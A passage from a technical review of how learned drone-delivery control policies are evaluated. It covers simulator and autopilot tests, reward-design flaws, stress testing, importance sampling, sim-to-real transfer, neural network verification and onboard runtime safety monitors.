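On the grid, a drone either moves one cell or stays where it is. For a more realistic test, Calyam and colleagues connected CEDA to PX4, an open-source autopilot, in a software-in-the-loop simulation, where the real autopilot software flies a simulated drone. Each of the five four-rotor drones had its own copy of PX4. A central program got a move from the policy, checked it, and sent the drone to a point 2 metres away, a scale at which the whole 100-by-100 grid is only 200 metres across.

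In matched missions, the share of patients reached fell from 97% on the grid to 70% with PX4. Missions with PX4 took about 40% more steps because a drone flown by real autopilot software needs time to accelerate, brake and settle at each point. The patients' timers kept running, which probably explains much of the drop.

The team also compared CEDA with two hand-written rules. One sends drones to the nearest patients, and the other serves the most urgent patients first.

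| With PX4 | CEDA | Nearest patient | Most urgent patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients reached | 70% | 64% | 17% |
| Drones with empty batteries (of 5) | 0.72 | 2.16 | 2.10 |
| Wind avoidance | 99.8% | 48.7% | 55.3% |
| Missions flown | 25 | 25 | 10 |

In the new simulator, CEDA reached about six percentage points more of the patients than the nearest-patient rule did, a statistically significant difference. On the original grid, the two methods did not differ significantly. Changing the simulator lowered the share of patients reached by more than four times CEDA's six-point lead.

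CEDA has a clearer advantage in preventing drones from running out of battery. An average of 0.72 drones per mission did so with CEDA, compared with two under the nearest-patient rule. This matters more for people on the ground than the difference in deliveries, because a drone with an empty battery falls. CEDA's record is still poor, with one empty battery for every 49 deliveries, at 35 deliveries per mission. The simulated disaster is deliberately harsh, so this is not an estimate of a real crash rate.

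The wind figures suggest that CEDA's advantage came from avoiding wind. Both hand-written rules find a way around obstacles but do little to avoid wind. A conventional route-finding algorithm can avoid it if the programmer counts each windy cell as, say, three ordinary ones. Calyam and colleagues did not include such an algorithm in the comparison. It might have saved as many batteries as CEDA did, and engineers could have checked it line by line. The experiment therefore shows that avoiding wind helps, but not whether a drone needs a learned policy to do it.

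The PX4 test also could not show whether CEDA still caused collisions, because the central program checked each move before the autopilot received it. The program rejected any move into an obstacle or off the grid, and reversed moves that would have brought two drones together. This is a sensible precaution for a real fleet, but it leaves the 9.9 collisions per mission on the grid as the only published evidence of how the policy behaves without those checks.

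Calyam and colleagues acknowledge several other limitations of the test. Wind drained the battery but did not push the drones, unlike the real gusts described earlier. Every position was known exactly. The network ran on an outside computer rather than on board. The battery model left out the weight of the cargo, although a 2-kilogram load adds 18% to the weight of a Matternet M2.

### More of the same hazard, and a new one

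New random maps are a mild test because the same generator produced the training maps. The Missouri team also tested under changed conditions, with mixed results.

CEDA performed well when a familiar hazard became more common. As the team varied hazard density in the PX4 simulation from half to twice the normal level, CEDA avoided wind at least 97% of the time, and its lead over the nearest-patient rule grew from 3 to 12 percentage points. When the drones started with 60% of a full charge, the share of patients CEDA reached fell to 34%. The most-urgent-first rule reached only 8%, but that rule also did much worse than CEDA with full batteries.

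Separate tests on the grid combined worse signal with more patients and tighter deadlines. The heavier workload cut triage efficiency by 26% to 30%, while worse signal changed it by at most 0.05. Worse signal mainly affected the drones' return, lowering the landing rate from 1.00 to 0.86 at the normal workload and to 0.69 at the heavy one. The main cause was drained batteries rather than failed commands, because a penalty intended to make flight safer had led the drones to take detours around hazards.

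Delay reduced performance the most. Holding back every action by four steps cut the share of patients reached from 70% to 28%, and drones often tried to land in the wrong place. The central program aimed for two decisions per second, so four steps take at least two seconds. The typical gap in 5G service after a bad handover lasts about as long, but it is temporary, whereas the simulated delay applied to every action. CEDA had never trained with delayed actions, and by the time an order to land took effect, the drone could have left the cell where it should have landed.

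Doubling the number of wind zones gives the policy more situations like those it trained on, but delay changes the relationship between an action and its result, on which the learned policy depends. A team that knows about delay can train the policy for it, as Calyam and colleagues plan to do. They found this weakness because they thought to test for it, and methods that search for failures automatically could find others.

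### Rewards in other studies

Simulated hazards have become more varied over the past few years. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize the Logistics Distribution Routes of Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (2020) routed drones around no-fly zones. In *Coordinated Multi-Drone Last-mile Delivery* (2025), the policy accounts for battery charge and customers' delays when it picks which neighbouring area a drone should serve next. In *A Heterogeneous Dual-Network Framework for Emergency Delivery UAVs* (2026), learning agents counter poor signal by choosing where to station drones that act as base stations and keep the delivery drones' command links working.

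In *UAV-MARL*, Guven and Parlak (2026) trained simulated drone fleets to carry supplies from depots to clinics on a map of Brussels 12 kilometres across. The simulation includes deadlines, three levels of urgency and limited communication between drones, but no physical hazards such as wind or obstacles. The drones fly at 50 metres per second (180 kilometres per hour), about three times the M2's cruising speed.

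The study's best learning method completed 100% of its missions' tasks with every fleet size. Each successful delivery earns 50 points and a mission includes at least 15, so the total reward should be 750 points or more. Yet after training, the average total reward for a fleet of ten was about −200. The only large penalties are for late or missed deliveries and for critical requests that expire, so the drones probably completed every task eventually, but many of them late.

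The reward in this study also favours the wrong patients in some situations. A delivery earns 50 points, with 20 more if it is critical. A late or missed delivery costs 15, and an expired critical request costs another 20. Suppose a drone has time for either one critical delivery or two routine ones:

critical delivery, two routine ones missed: 50 + 20 − 2 × 15 = 40

two routine deliveries, critical one missed: 2 × 50 − 15 − 20 = 65

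A policy that maximises this reward lets the critical patient die. If the penalty for an expired critical request were 50 instead of 20, the second total would fall to 35, below the first, and the reward would favour saving the critical patient. Most missions may never force this choice. Guven and Parlak compared their method only with other learning methods that used the same reward, so their comparisons could not reveal the problem.

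*Robust Energy-Aware Routing for Air-Ground Cooperative Multi-UAV Delivery…* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies drones that deliver parcels from a moving truck. A hand-written planner chooses the route and models both the direction and strength of the wind. Before each leg, it checks that the battery has enough charge to get the drone back, plus a margin. A learned policy handles only the local flying, such as steering between buildings and keeping away from other drones.

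That learned policy gets 20 points for reaching its goal and loses 2 for hitting a building. It also loses 0.2 points per step, and a step lasts about two seconds, so hitting a building loses as many points as 20 seconds of flying. Unless a collision also ends the flight and forfeits the 20 points, the policy scores higher by scraping a building whenever going around it would add more than 20 seconds. The penalty for being d metres from another drone is 400/(d² + 50) points per step. At any distance below about 12 metres, this is more than the penalty for hitting a building.

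Errors like these are common in related research. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) proposes eight simple checks for reward functions and applies them to 19 published studies of reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. The checks exposed several recurring design flaws. Someone can do this kind of check without a simulator by writing down two outcomes that any doctor or pilot would rank the same way, adding up the reward for each, and seeing whether the better outcome has the higher total.

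| Study | Hazards | Compared with | Unfamiliar conditions | Tested in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calyam and colleagues | Obstacles, wind zones, low-signal zones | Four learning methods, simple dispatch rules | Denser hazards, low charge, delay, missing inputs | Simulation, partly with real autopilot software |
| Guven and Parlak | None | Other learning methods | New random requests on the same map | Simulation |
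| Li and colleagues | Wind with direction, buildings, other drones | Fixed and short-sighted planners | Wind that changes during the flight | Simulation |
| Habel and colleagues | Fan wind, gates | The same learned planner with a standard controller | Courses with more gates and fans | Real indoor flights with a 50-gram drone |

In the only study in the table with real flights, the policy did not have to plan for patients, cargo or a battery limit. CEDA has undergone the widest range of tests, which is largely why its weaknesses are better known. A policy with a perfect score on an easier simulator may have the same weaknesses, undetected because no one has tested for them.

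### Patients who are hard to reach

A policy can neglect some patients without any one reward being obviously wrong. To check for this, Calyam and colleagues used Jain's fairness index, a measure from computer networking. For n groups with delivery rates x₁ to xₙ, it is

(x₁ + … + xₙ)² ÷ (n × (x₁² + … + xₙ²))

The index is 1 when every group has the same rate. CEDA scored approximately 1.0 across stable, urgent and critical patients. But the index changes little with moderate differences. If drones reached every stable and urgent patient but only 80% of critical ones, the index would still be 0.99. The team also tracked response times and each class's delivery rate, which are more informative.

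None of these figures compares patients by location, and CEDA's reward gives a reason to. Besides the 8 points for choosing a patient whose route runs mostly through low signal, the policy loses 6 points if the route runs mostly through wind. A patient in a valley with poor coverage is therefore worth less than an equally sick patient on open ground, every time. Suppose one patient in ten lives in such a place and the drones reach 60% of them, while reaching everyone else. The overall delivery rate is then

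0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 100% = 96%

This happens to equal CEDA's reported rate. If the hard-to-reach patients are spread evenly across the three triage classes, the fairness index is exactly 1. There is no evidence that CEDA neglects these patients. However, the simulator moves its hazard zones, so no place stays disadvantaged for long, whereas real valleys and coverage gaps are fixed. The flights in Manipur and Nagaland lost their tracking data over forest and mountains, the kind of terrain where a medical drone saves the most time.

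Raising the reward for remote patients would send drones into worse conditions more often, increasing the risk to the aircraft and to anyone below. Another way to serve these patients is by road. *Cooperative Learning-Based Joint UAV and Human Courier Scheduling for Emergency Medical Delivery* describes a learned scheduler that divides emergency deliveries between drones and human couriers. CEDA has no couriers, so a patient its drones avoid receives no delivery. In a real service, dispatch staff could send a van if the software alerted them early enough that no drone was coming.

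## Searching for failures in simulation and comparing simulation with flight

CEDA's main scores came from 100 missions on random maps, which is a poor way to find rare failures. If a policy loses its whole fleet in one mission out of 5,000, a test of 100 random missions has only a 2% chance of including such a mission. Including one would lower the average share of patients reached by about one percentage point, which looks like ordinary variation.

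A score can also miss the failure altogether. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) trained several policies to steer a four-rotor drone between pillars, then tested them all on the same 10,240 simulated flights. One policy had a success rate of 100% even though it flew through a pillar in 99% of the flights, because a flight counted as a success if the drone got within 20 centimetres of its goal.

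Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) give three reasons why it is hard to find failures through random simulation. A well-designed system rarely fails, so the tester needs an enormous number of runs. A long flight can go wrong in a vast number of ways. And a system may have several unrelated weaknesses, so finding one does not lead the tester to the others.

### Falsification and adaptive stress testing

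*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) divides the search for failures into three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely one, and estimating the probability of failure. In black-box testing, the tester sets the conditions, runs the simulation and looks at the outcome without examining the code. The methods therefore suit neural networks, as *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out.

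Falsification is the search for any failure. The tester writes a safety rule, such as "stay at least 1.5 metres from every obstacle", and measures how close each simulated flight comes to breaking it. An optimisation algorithm then varies the conditions to bring the flights closer to breaking it. If a west wind leaves 4 metres of clearance and a south-west wind leaves 3, the algorithm tries a south wind next. It then adjusts the gusts' strength and timing until a flight breaks the rule or the computing budget runs out. For a medical drone, the rule could also be "deliver the blood within 60 minutes".

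If the drone breaks a safety rule in simulation, this proves that the simulated system can fail, but the conditions may be unrealistic. For example, a search algorithm with no limit on wind speed may find only crashes in hurricane-force winds.

Adaptive stress testing avoids this by accounting for how probable each disturbance is. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) describes it as using reinforcement learning to find the most likely failures under a stated probability model. The tester trains an opponent for the policy that picks a disturbance at each step, such as a gust or a late position report. The opponent is rewarded for causing a failure and penalized for improbable choices, typically in proportion to the logarithm of their probability.

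Suppose one extreme gust, with a probability of 1 in 100,000, would blow the drone into a building. A moderate gust, a two-second signal gap and a 5-metre position error would together cause the same crash, and each has a probability of 1 in 20. If they are independent, the scores are:

extreme gust: ln(1/100,000) = −11.5

three moderate disturbances: 3 × ln(1/20) = ln(1/8,000) = −9.0

The opponent learns to use the combination of three disturbances, which is more than twelve times as likely as the extreme gust. An engineer would probably have tested the extreme gust anyway, but might never have tried the combination. A talk at JuliaCon (2025), a programming conference, used a similar example, in which a series of observation errors misleads a collision-avoidance controller until two aircraft collide.

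Both methods need a simulator, a model of the disturbances and a definition of failure, so *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook on these techniques by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, starts with how to formulate the problem. If the definition of failure covers only crashes, the search will never report a drone that stays safely on the ground while a patient bleeds. A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety, because the algorithm may not have tried the disturbances that cause them.

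### A worked example of importance sampling

To estimate how often a drone fails, a tester can simulate far more dangerous flights than would normally occur and then correct for having done so. This is called importance sampling. Each failed run counts in proportion to its weight:

weight = probability of the conditions in real operation ÷ probability in the test

Suppose strong gusts occur on one flight in 1,000, and the policy crashes on 20% of those flights and on no others. The true crash rate is 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000. The tester does not know this, and runs 1,000 simulations with strong gusts in half of them.

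| | Share of real flights | Share of test | Weight | Runs | Crashes | Weighted crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong gusts | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 500 | 100 | 0.2 |
| Other weather | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The raw crash rate is 10%, but this does not estimate the crash rate in real operation. The weighted rate is 0.2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0002, which is correct. With 1,000 ordinary random runs, the tester would have had an 82% chance of seeing no crashes. The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 10% of its value, and matching that precision would take around 560,000 ordinary runs.

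That saving depends on other weather being safe. If one of those 500 runs had crashed, its weight of 1.998 would have raised the estimate to 0.0022, eleven times as high. Under the rule of three, 500 runs without a crash show only that the crash rate in other weather is below 0.006, which is 30 times the estimate for all flights. The tester would need 15,000 crash-free runs in other weather to lower that limit to 0.0002.

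The weights also depend on the assumed frequency of gusts. If strong gusts actually occur on one flight in 100, the crash rate is ten times higher than estimated, and running more simulations would not reveal the error. Hourly average wind records cannot show how often gusts occur.

Choosing which cases to oversample also takes judgement. Lipkis and Agogino warn in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that common shortcuts introduce the bias of the expert who chooses the cases. They train an opponent to cause failures, as in adaptive stress testing, then draw test conditions based on its behaviour and reweight the results. This can uncover dangers that the expert would have left out, but only if the simulator includes them.

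### Obstacle courses designed to trap a drone

Researchers have applied this kind of search to drones in the UAV Testing Competition, which began in 2024. Entrants write programs that generate tests for PX4-Avoidance, an open-source system that uses a camera to steer drones around obstacles. Each test places boxes in a simulated 70-by-40-metre area that the drone has to cross. Entries score points for bringing the drone close to the boxes and for varying the layouts. Any distance under 1.5 metres counts as dangerous.

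*Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (Shrinah and Eder, 2025) describes the program that won overall in 2025. It places two walls in the drone's way. The first blocks the route at an angle, with a third of its length on one side of the route and two-thirds on the other. PX4-Avoidance favours headings close to the direction of its goal, so the drone flies along the shorter part. The second wall stands at right angles to the first, just far enough away to leave a path, so the drone has to fly an S-bend close to both walls as it turns back towards its goal.

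A full simulation of one test takes several minutes, so the program first screens layouts in a simplified simulator that is about ten times faster. It then runs only the promising ones in the full simulator.

Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, replaced the simplified simulator with a neural network. They ran 2,716 random two-box layouts in the full simulator and trained the network to predict how close the drone would come to the boxes. When they used the network to choose layouts, 42% brought the drone within 1.5 metres of a box, compared with about 10% of random layouts. The predictions worked less well on missions with a different kind of flight path, even after the researchers rotated and shifted each mission to match the training mission.

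The 42% describes the results of the search, not the drone's safety, because a close pass is not a crash and nobody knows how often a real drone would meet such layouts. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the Norwegian certification company DNV, makes the second point about any test that deliberately oversamples risky cases.

PX4-Avoidance is hand-written, and Shrinah and Eder could design their trap partly because they knew how its planner chooses a path. A neural network has no readable rules for that choice, so a tester has to rely more on automated search.

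The competition takes place in simulation, so its scores don't measure how many of the close passes would happen to a real drone. The same test can also turn out differently from run to run, because the timing of messages between the autopilot and the simulator varies slightly. Testers should therefore rerun each failed test, perhaps ten times. If the failure recurs in nine of those runs, it probably has a cause that engineers can find. Even a single recurrence matters, because a fleet may fly the same route thousands of times.

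Starting from recorded flights helps keep tests realistic. *Automated System-level Testing of Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2024) cites work by Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella on generating simulated tests "in the neighborhood of real flights". A tester might take the log of a delivery in Tolleson, check that the simulator reproduces the flight, and then add a crane and raise it a metre at a time until the drone hits it. Any failure then occurs in conditions close to those of a real flight, and the team can fly the same route again. However, the search stays close to the places and weather in which the fleet has already flown.

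Language models can also write test scenarios. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2025) describes a system that generates simulator settings from short prompts, including one about delivering emergency supplies after a natural disaster. Two evaluators judged all 25 scenarios relevant and useful. This suggests the system could save engineers time, but a relevant scenario does not necessarily expose a fault.

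### From a second simulator to real flight

A policy may succeed by relying on an error in its training simulator, or fail in ways that a real drone would not. Teams therefore move from simulation to flight in stages, replacing more of the simulated parts with real ones at each stage.

| Stage | What is real | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second simulator with autopilot software | Autopilot code | Reliance on quirks of the first simulator | Mistakes that both simulators share |
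| Hardware-in-the-loop simulation | Flight computer | Slow computation, delayed messages | Errors in simulated air and motors |
| Real drone among virtual obstacles | Drone, motors, indoor air | Wrong thrust or response in the simulator | Camera faults, outdoor wind |
| Outdoor flight | Everything on that day | Faults that appear only in combination | Rare or very dangerous conditions |

CEDA went as far as the first row, where the share of patients it reached fell by more than a quarter.

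Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-Fly*, present a complete sequence for small four-rotor drones. They use a second simulator to check that the policy still works under different physics and to find biases in the first. Next, a real drone flies in an empty room while a computer feeds the policy camera images of a virtual obstacle course. A collision with a virtual gate breaks nothing, but the motors, the air and the delays are real. (Sun and colleagues call this stage hardware-in-the-loop too, although the drone really flies.)

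They also measured the hardware and copied the results into the simulator. They used a test stand to record the motor's thrust at throttle settings from 0% to 100%. To measure delay, they sent the same sudden turn command to the real and simulated drones and compared the responses. Commands took about 90 milliseconds to take effect when the policy ran on a ground computer, and less than 30 when it ran on board. A Matternet M2 at cruise speed travels 1.4 metres in 90 milliseconds. Sun and colleagues warn that ignoring such delays can make a drone oscillate or lose control, which is one reason to be wary of policies trained without them.

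#### What ten clean flights can show

Tan and colleagues similarly flew their best policy on 100 routes in the training simulator, then repeated the routes in Gazebo, a second simulator, with PX4 as the autopilot. For each flight, they measured the maximum depth to which the drone's centre entered a pillar. The average rose from 0.1 millimetres in the training simulator to 18.8 millimetres in Gazebo, where the worst case was 97.1 millimetres.

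The average incursion depth of 18.8 millimetres includes flights with no incursion, so it understates how far the drone went into a pillar when it entered one. Since no flight went deeper than 97.1 millimetres, at least 20 of the 100 must have entered a pillar to produce that average. The drone's path typically differed by 37 centimetres between the two simulators, far more than the incursion depths would lead one to expect.

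The team then flew a tenth of the routes with a real drone and recorded no incursions. This is encouraging, but if one flight in five had an incursion, ten flights in a row would still have none about 11% of the time. In a separate test, the drone flew 12 legs through a cluttered course and went 8 centimetres into a pillar on one of them.

Tan and colleagues suggest making the pillars larger in training to allow for the error. A margin of 10 centimetres would have covered every incursion they measured in Gazebo and in flight. But the drone flew at about 1 metre per second, cameras around the room tracked its position, and the policy had an exact map of the pillars. An M2 flying at 16 metres per second and relying on GPS could need a margin many times larger.

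The policies' ranking also changed with the conditions. On familiar layouts, a rival policy never hit a pillar and reached every goal, while Tan and colleagues' policy hit a pillar on 0.44% of flights. With twice as many pillars, placed closer together, the rival reached only 58% of its goals, while Tan and colleagues' policy reached 99%. An operator choosing by the first test alone would have picked the policy that performed worse in crowded surroundings.

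#### Manoeuvres that failed on hardware

*Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone trained to fly through narrow, tilted gaps using only its own camera and motion sensors. The real drone had 5 centimetres to spare above and below, and passed through 29 of 30 gaps tilted by up to 60 degrees and 27 of 30 steeper ones. The results are impressive for a policy trained entirely in simulation, but one failure in 30 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 15%.

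On a course with three closely spaced gaps, some policies that completed the course in simulation failed when a real drone flew among virtual gaps. The drone hit the edge of the second or third gap. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference between the real and simulated drones' motion after the first gap, so an accumulation of small errors did not fully explain the failures.

The suspected cause of the failure is the policy's memory. The neural network carries information from one camera image to the next, so slightly different images may have given it a different internal representation of the course, even though the drone was in the right place at the right speed. The drone also had less room to recover than in a single-gap flight. If this explanation is right, testers of a policy with memory should compare the network's internal state in simulation and in flight, as well as the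 flight paths. They should also test whole missions, because a delivery drone that handles a take-off, a gusty leg and a landing separately may still fail when one follows another.

Wu and colleagues helped their policy transfer by pushing the simulated drone with random forces during training and randomly altering how it responded to commands. Without either of these, the camera-based policy succeeded much less often at tilts of 60 and 80 degrees. The success rate barely fell for versions given exact position data, so testing a policy with perfect information may miss a weakness that appears once it has to rely on its own sensors.

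### A learned driver outside its training conditions

A car study shows how far a reported success rate can fall under independent testing. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, tested a learned controller that spins a reversing car through 180 degrees. Its reported success rate was 90.11% on dry asphalt from one starting condition. They ran 1,152 simulated trials with different weather, starting conditions and controller settings, and also required the car to have stopped spinning and sliding by the end. The controller passed only 16.9% of the trials.

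Much of that fall comes from the test's design. The trials varied two of the controller's own settings, the speed at which it starts to turn and the angle at which it starts to straighten out. This is a bit like changing an autopilot's code before testing it, and six of the 12 combinations never passed. A quarter of the trials also began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road, when it was probably still settling on its suspension. None of those trials passed, but real cars do not drop into place before a manoeuvre.

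With the best combination of settings, 54 of 96 trials passed. All 54 were among the 72 trials with a later start, so the pass rate for those trials was 75%. This rate is fairer to compare with the reported 90%, but it is biased upward because the combination was chosen as the best of 12 after the results were known.

The study's evidence about scoring is stronger. The simulator's built-in score allowed a larger error and kept measuring after the controller had handed back control. The best combination by that score had a 54.2% success rate, but the controller did not complete the turn in any of those trials. It stopped at about 158 degrees, and the car coasted the rest of the way.

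Chandra Shekar and colleagues then used the simulations to choose a safe speed for two real runs in a car park. They predicted that the car would complete the turn and stay stable, and it did, turning 179 and 171 degrees. In successful trials, however, the simulated car's sideways acceleration peaked at an average of 17 metres per second squared, about twice what tyres can deliver on a dry road, yet it leaned only about a tenth as far as the real car. The researchers concluded that the simulated suspension was too stiff. The simulator was good enough to predict how far the car would turn, but not whether it would roll over.

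### When to believe a simulator

Balci (1998) defines a valid model as one that is accurate enough for the study's purpose, within the range of conditions it is meant for. A simulator is therefore credible only for a particular claim.

An example claim for a drone with the M2's published range and speed is that, with 2 kilograms on board, it can fly 4 kilometres out and back in an 8-metre-per-second wind along the route and land with at least 20% of its charge. The headwind formula from earlier predicts that the trip will use 71% of the battery, leaving 29%. The claim therefore still holds if the formula underestimates battery use by up to 9 percentage points.

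| Requirement | Evidence for this claim |
|---|---|
| Validated physics | Power measured at several airspeeds and loads, not only in a hover |
| Measured error | Predicted and actual battery use compared flight by flight, including the worst case |
| Coverage of the operating envelope | Flights near the wind limit, with a full load and a cold or ageing battery |
| Predictions fixed before the flight | Expected battery use and permitted error written down before take-off |

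If real flights in that wind use 76% of the battery, the simulator is off by 5 points but the claim still holds. If they use 82%, the claim is false. Engineers should then correct the simulator, but they cannot count those flights as a test of the corrected version. They need new flights, with new predictions recorded beforehand, because otherwise they could easily adjust the drag or battery model afterwards until the simulation fits.

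Coverage is hard to judge because conditions interact. Five levels each of wind, load, battery age, temperature and signal make 3,125 combinations. Chandra Shekar and colleagues tried a search that began with the extreme values, then concentrated on the boundary between passing and failing. It ran 631 of the 1,152 trials and found 181 of the 195 that passed. It tried every value of every setting at least once, so a simple checklist would have shown complete coverage, but it missed two small groups of passing trials. A similar search for failures could miss a small dangerous region in the same way.

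Even with these limits, simulation can supply evidence that flight cannot. It can show what happens when a loaded drone's battery fails in a gust over a town, which would be too dangerous to test in flight. A simulator can also repeat the same conditions, such as a storm, for every new version of a policy. Tan and colleagues, for example, tested all their policies on the same 10,240 flights. A simulator can also run thousands of flights overnight.

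Running more simulations does not correct a biased simulator. In the importance-sampling example, the policy crashed in 20% of strong simulated gusts. If the real drone crashed in 40% of strong gusts, the true crash rate would be twice the estimate, and a million more simulated runs would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. The most useful real flights therefore check the numbers that most affect the estimate. In this example, those flights would measure the crash rate in strong gusts over empty ground.

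Butler and colleagues warn that coordination methods that work in simulation may make real drones in a fleet oscillate or deadlock, for instance if two drones keep giving way to each other. The number of possible situations grows exponentially with the size of the fleet. Evidence from one drone can support claims about its battery use or its path around a building, but to claim that 50 drones can share a landing area, a team also has to compare simulation with flights by several drones at once.

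## Mathematical guarantees and onboard monitors

Simulation can test a drone's control policy against only a finite number of gusts. If the policy is a neural network, a mathematical proof can establish that its output stays within stated bounds for every input in a stated range. When the policy is too large or its surroundings are too complicated for a proof, engineers can instead add a runtime monitor, a simpler onboard check that overrides the policy when the drone is about to break a limit.

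### A proof about two hidden units

Suppose a network takes the crosswind w, in metres per second, and outputs how many metres the drone should shift upwind. It has two hidden units, each of which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

a = max(0, w)

b = max(0, −w)

shift = 2a + 2b

The claim to prove is that for every crosswind from −4 to 4, the shift is at most 10 metres, the half-width of the Matternet M2's normal flight corridor in Zurich. Interval arithmetic bounds the network's output for the whole range in one calculation. If w is between −4 and 4, then a and b are each between 0 and 4, so the shift is between 0 and 2 × 4 + 2 × 4 = 16 metres. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because a and b can never both be 4 at the same time.

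Splitting the range at zero solves this. For winds from −4 to 0, a is 0 and b is at most 4, so the shift is at most 8 metres. For winds from 0 to 4, a is at most 4 and b is 0, which gives the same bound, so the two calculations cover every crosswind in the range.

Larger networks can need far more splits. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of zero and positive units, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verification tools avoid checking most of them by computing tighter bounds and splitting only where the bounds are too loose. In an annual contest between these tools, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call the verification of neural networks an open problem. One difficulty is that many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers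 round numbers, so a result very close to the limit can depend on how the computer runs the network. Proving a bound of 8 metres when the limit is 10 leaves a margin for rounding errors.

### The collision-avoidance networks

The best-known proofs concern ACAS Xu, a system that tells an uncrewed aircraft whether to turn left or right to avoid another aircraft. Its developers tried replacing its table of advice, which took up more than 2 gigabytes, with 45 neural networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 hidden units.

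*Reluplex* (2017) describes a tool that checked ten properties of these networks. The tool proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. It proved another property for 41 networks, which took 4.6 days of computing, and ran out of time on the other four. It also found an input for which one network contradicted the original table, confirming a discrepancy that simulations had already shown. The tool used rounded arithmetic for speed and checked the accumulated error, but its proofs were not fully guaranteed to be correct.

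Proving that a network's individual outputs are correct does not prove that two aircraft will miss each other, because the network gives new advice every second and the aircraft takes time to turn. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed early prototype networks together with the motion of the aircraft. They started from every position in which the two aircraft were within 500 feet of each other, worked backwards a second at a time, and looked for a path from a safe starting point. They found several such paths, even assuming perfect sensors, immediate compliance with the advice and an intruder that flew straight.

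### How far proofs about drones have come

To prove something about a whole flight, a tool computes the reachable set, which contains every state the drone could be in after each step. The set has to be slightly too large to leave nothing out, and the excess tends to grow. Suppose the drone's position is known to within 1 metre and its speed to within 0.5 metres per second. If the tool ignores the controller's corrections, the position is uncertain by 6 metres after ten seconds and 31 metres after a minute. Better tools account for these corrections but still lose precision. In a drone example in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (2026), when the flight was made five times as long, the computed set was typically 18.6 times as large as the set found by sampling. Splitting the problem into parts cut this ratio to 6.2.

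Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, compared six tools on 12 standard problems. Their own tool handled ten, more than any other. None of the six could handle a drone with a full 12-number state and a neural network with three layers of 64 units, although the problem covered only five seconds of flight and had no wind. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) computes reachable sets over one second for a simplified drone and a network with two layers of 32 units. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026) covers up to five seconds, but for a drone that moves in two dimensions under a conventional controller.

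Proofs that include wind have so far assumed very little of it. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) presents a learned controller that returns a drone to its target despite a sideways disturbance of up to 0.003 metres per second squared. By Huang's estimate, an 8-metre-per-second wind accelerates a 0.83-kilogram drone by more than 150 times as much. The analysis also covers only positions within 40 centimetres of the target horizontally. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) allows a changing disturbance, but assumes that the controller receives its value as an input. Its evidence that a drone recovers from every state in a region is a million simulated starts without a failure, which, by the rule of three, is consistent with a failure rate of up to three in a million.

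The number of steps may not be an obstacle to verifying a routing policy. A policy that decides every ten seconds makes 36 decisions on the six-minute flight across Lake Zurich, fewer than the 50 steps in Akinwande and colleagues' five-second test. The inputs are a bigger obstacle, because a medical router also has to account for wind maps, signal maps, other drones and patients, none of which these proofs include.

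A theorem about training gives an even weaker guarantee. Tan and colleagues trained a drone to fly between pillars and proved that, under certain assumptions, their training repeatedly produces policies that come arbitrarily close to meeting a safety limit. The limit applies to a score averaged over many simulated flights, with extra weight on the worst moments, so the theorem does not rule out a collision on any particular flight.

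### Guarding a policy that nobody has proved safe

A monitor only has to be correct about when to take over, which is usually a smaller problem than choosing a route. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the approach to work from 1998 and 2001 on using "simplicity to control complexity". ASTM, an American standards organisation, publishes the usual reference for aircraft, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). Its design has four trusted parts around the untrusted function: an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions.

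Suppose a drone with the M2's speed arrives at a clinic with emergency blood and finds an ambulance parked on the landing pad. The learned policy hovers and waits. The nearest other landing site is 2 kilometres away, directly into an 8-metre-per-second wind. The battery will last another 480 seconds, of which the operator wants to keep 90 for landing, and hovering uses as much power as cruising. (The distance and battery figures are invented.) The monitor repeats these steps every second:

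1. **Estimate the state.** The input manager collects the position, wind and battery charge, rejects impossible values and checks the sensors against one another.
2. **Predict.** At an airspeed of 16 metres per second, the drone would cover the ground at 8, so it needs 250 seconds to reach the other site.
3. **Check the limit.** With the landing reserve, the drone needs 340 seconds of battery. The policy can therefore wait for 480 − 340 = 140 seconds.
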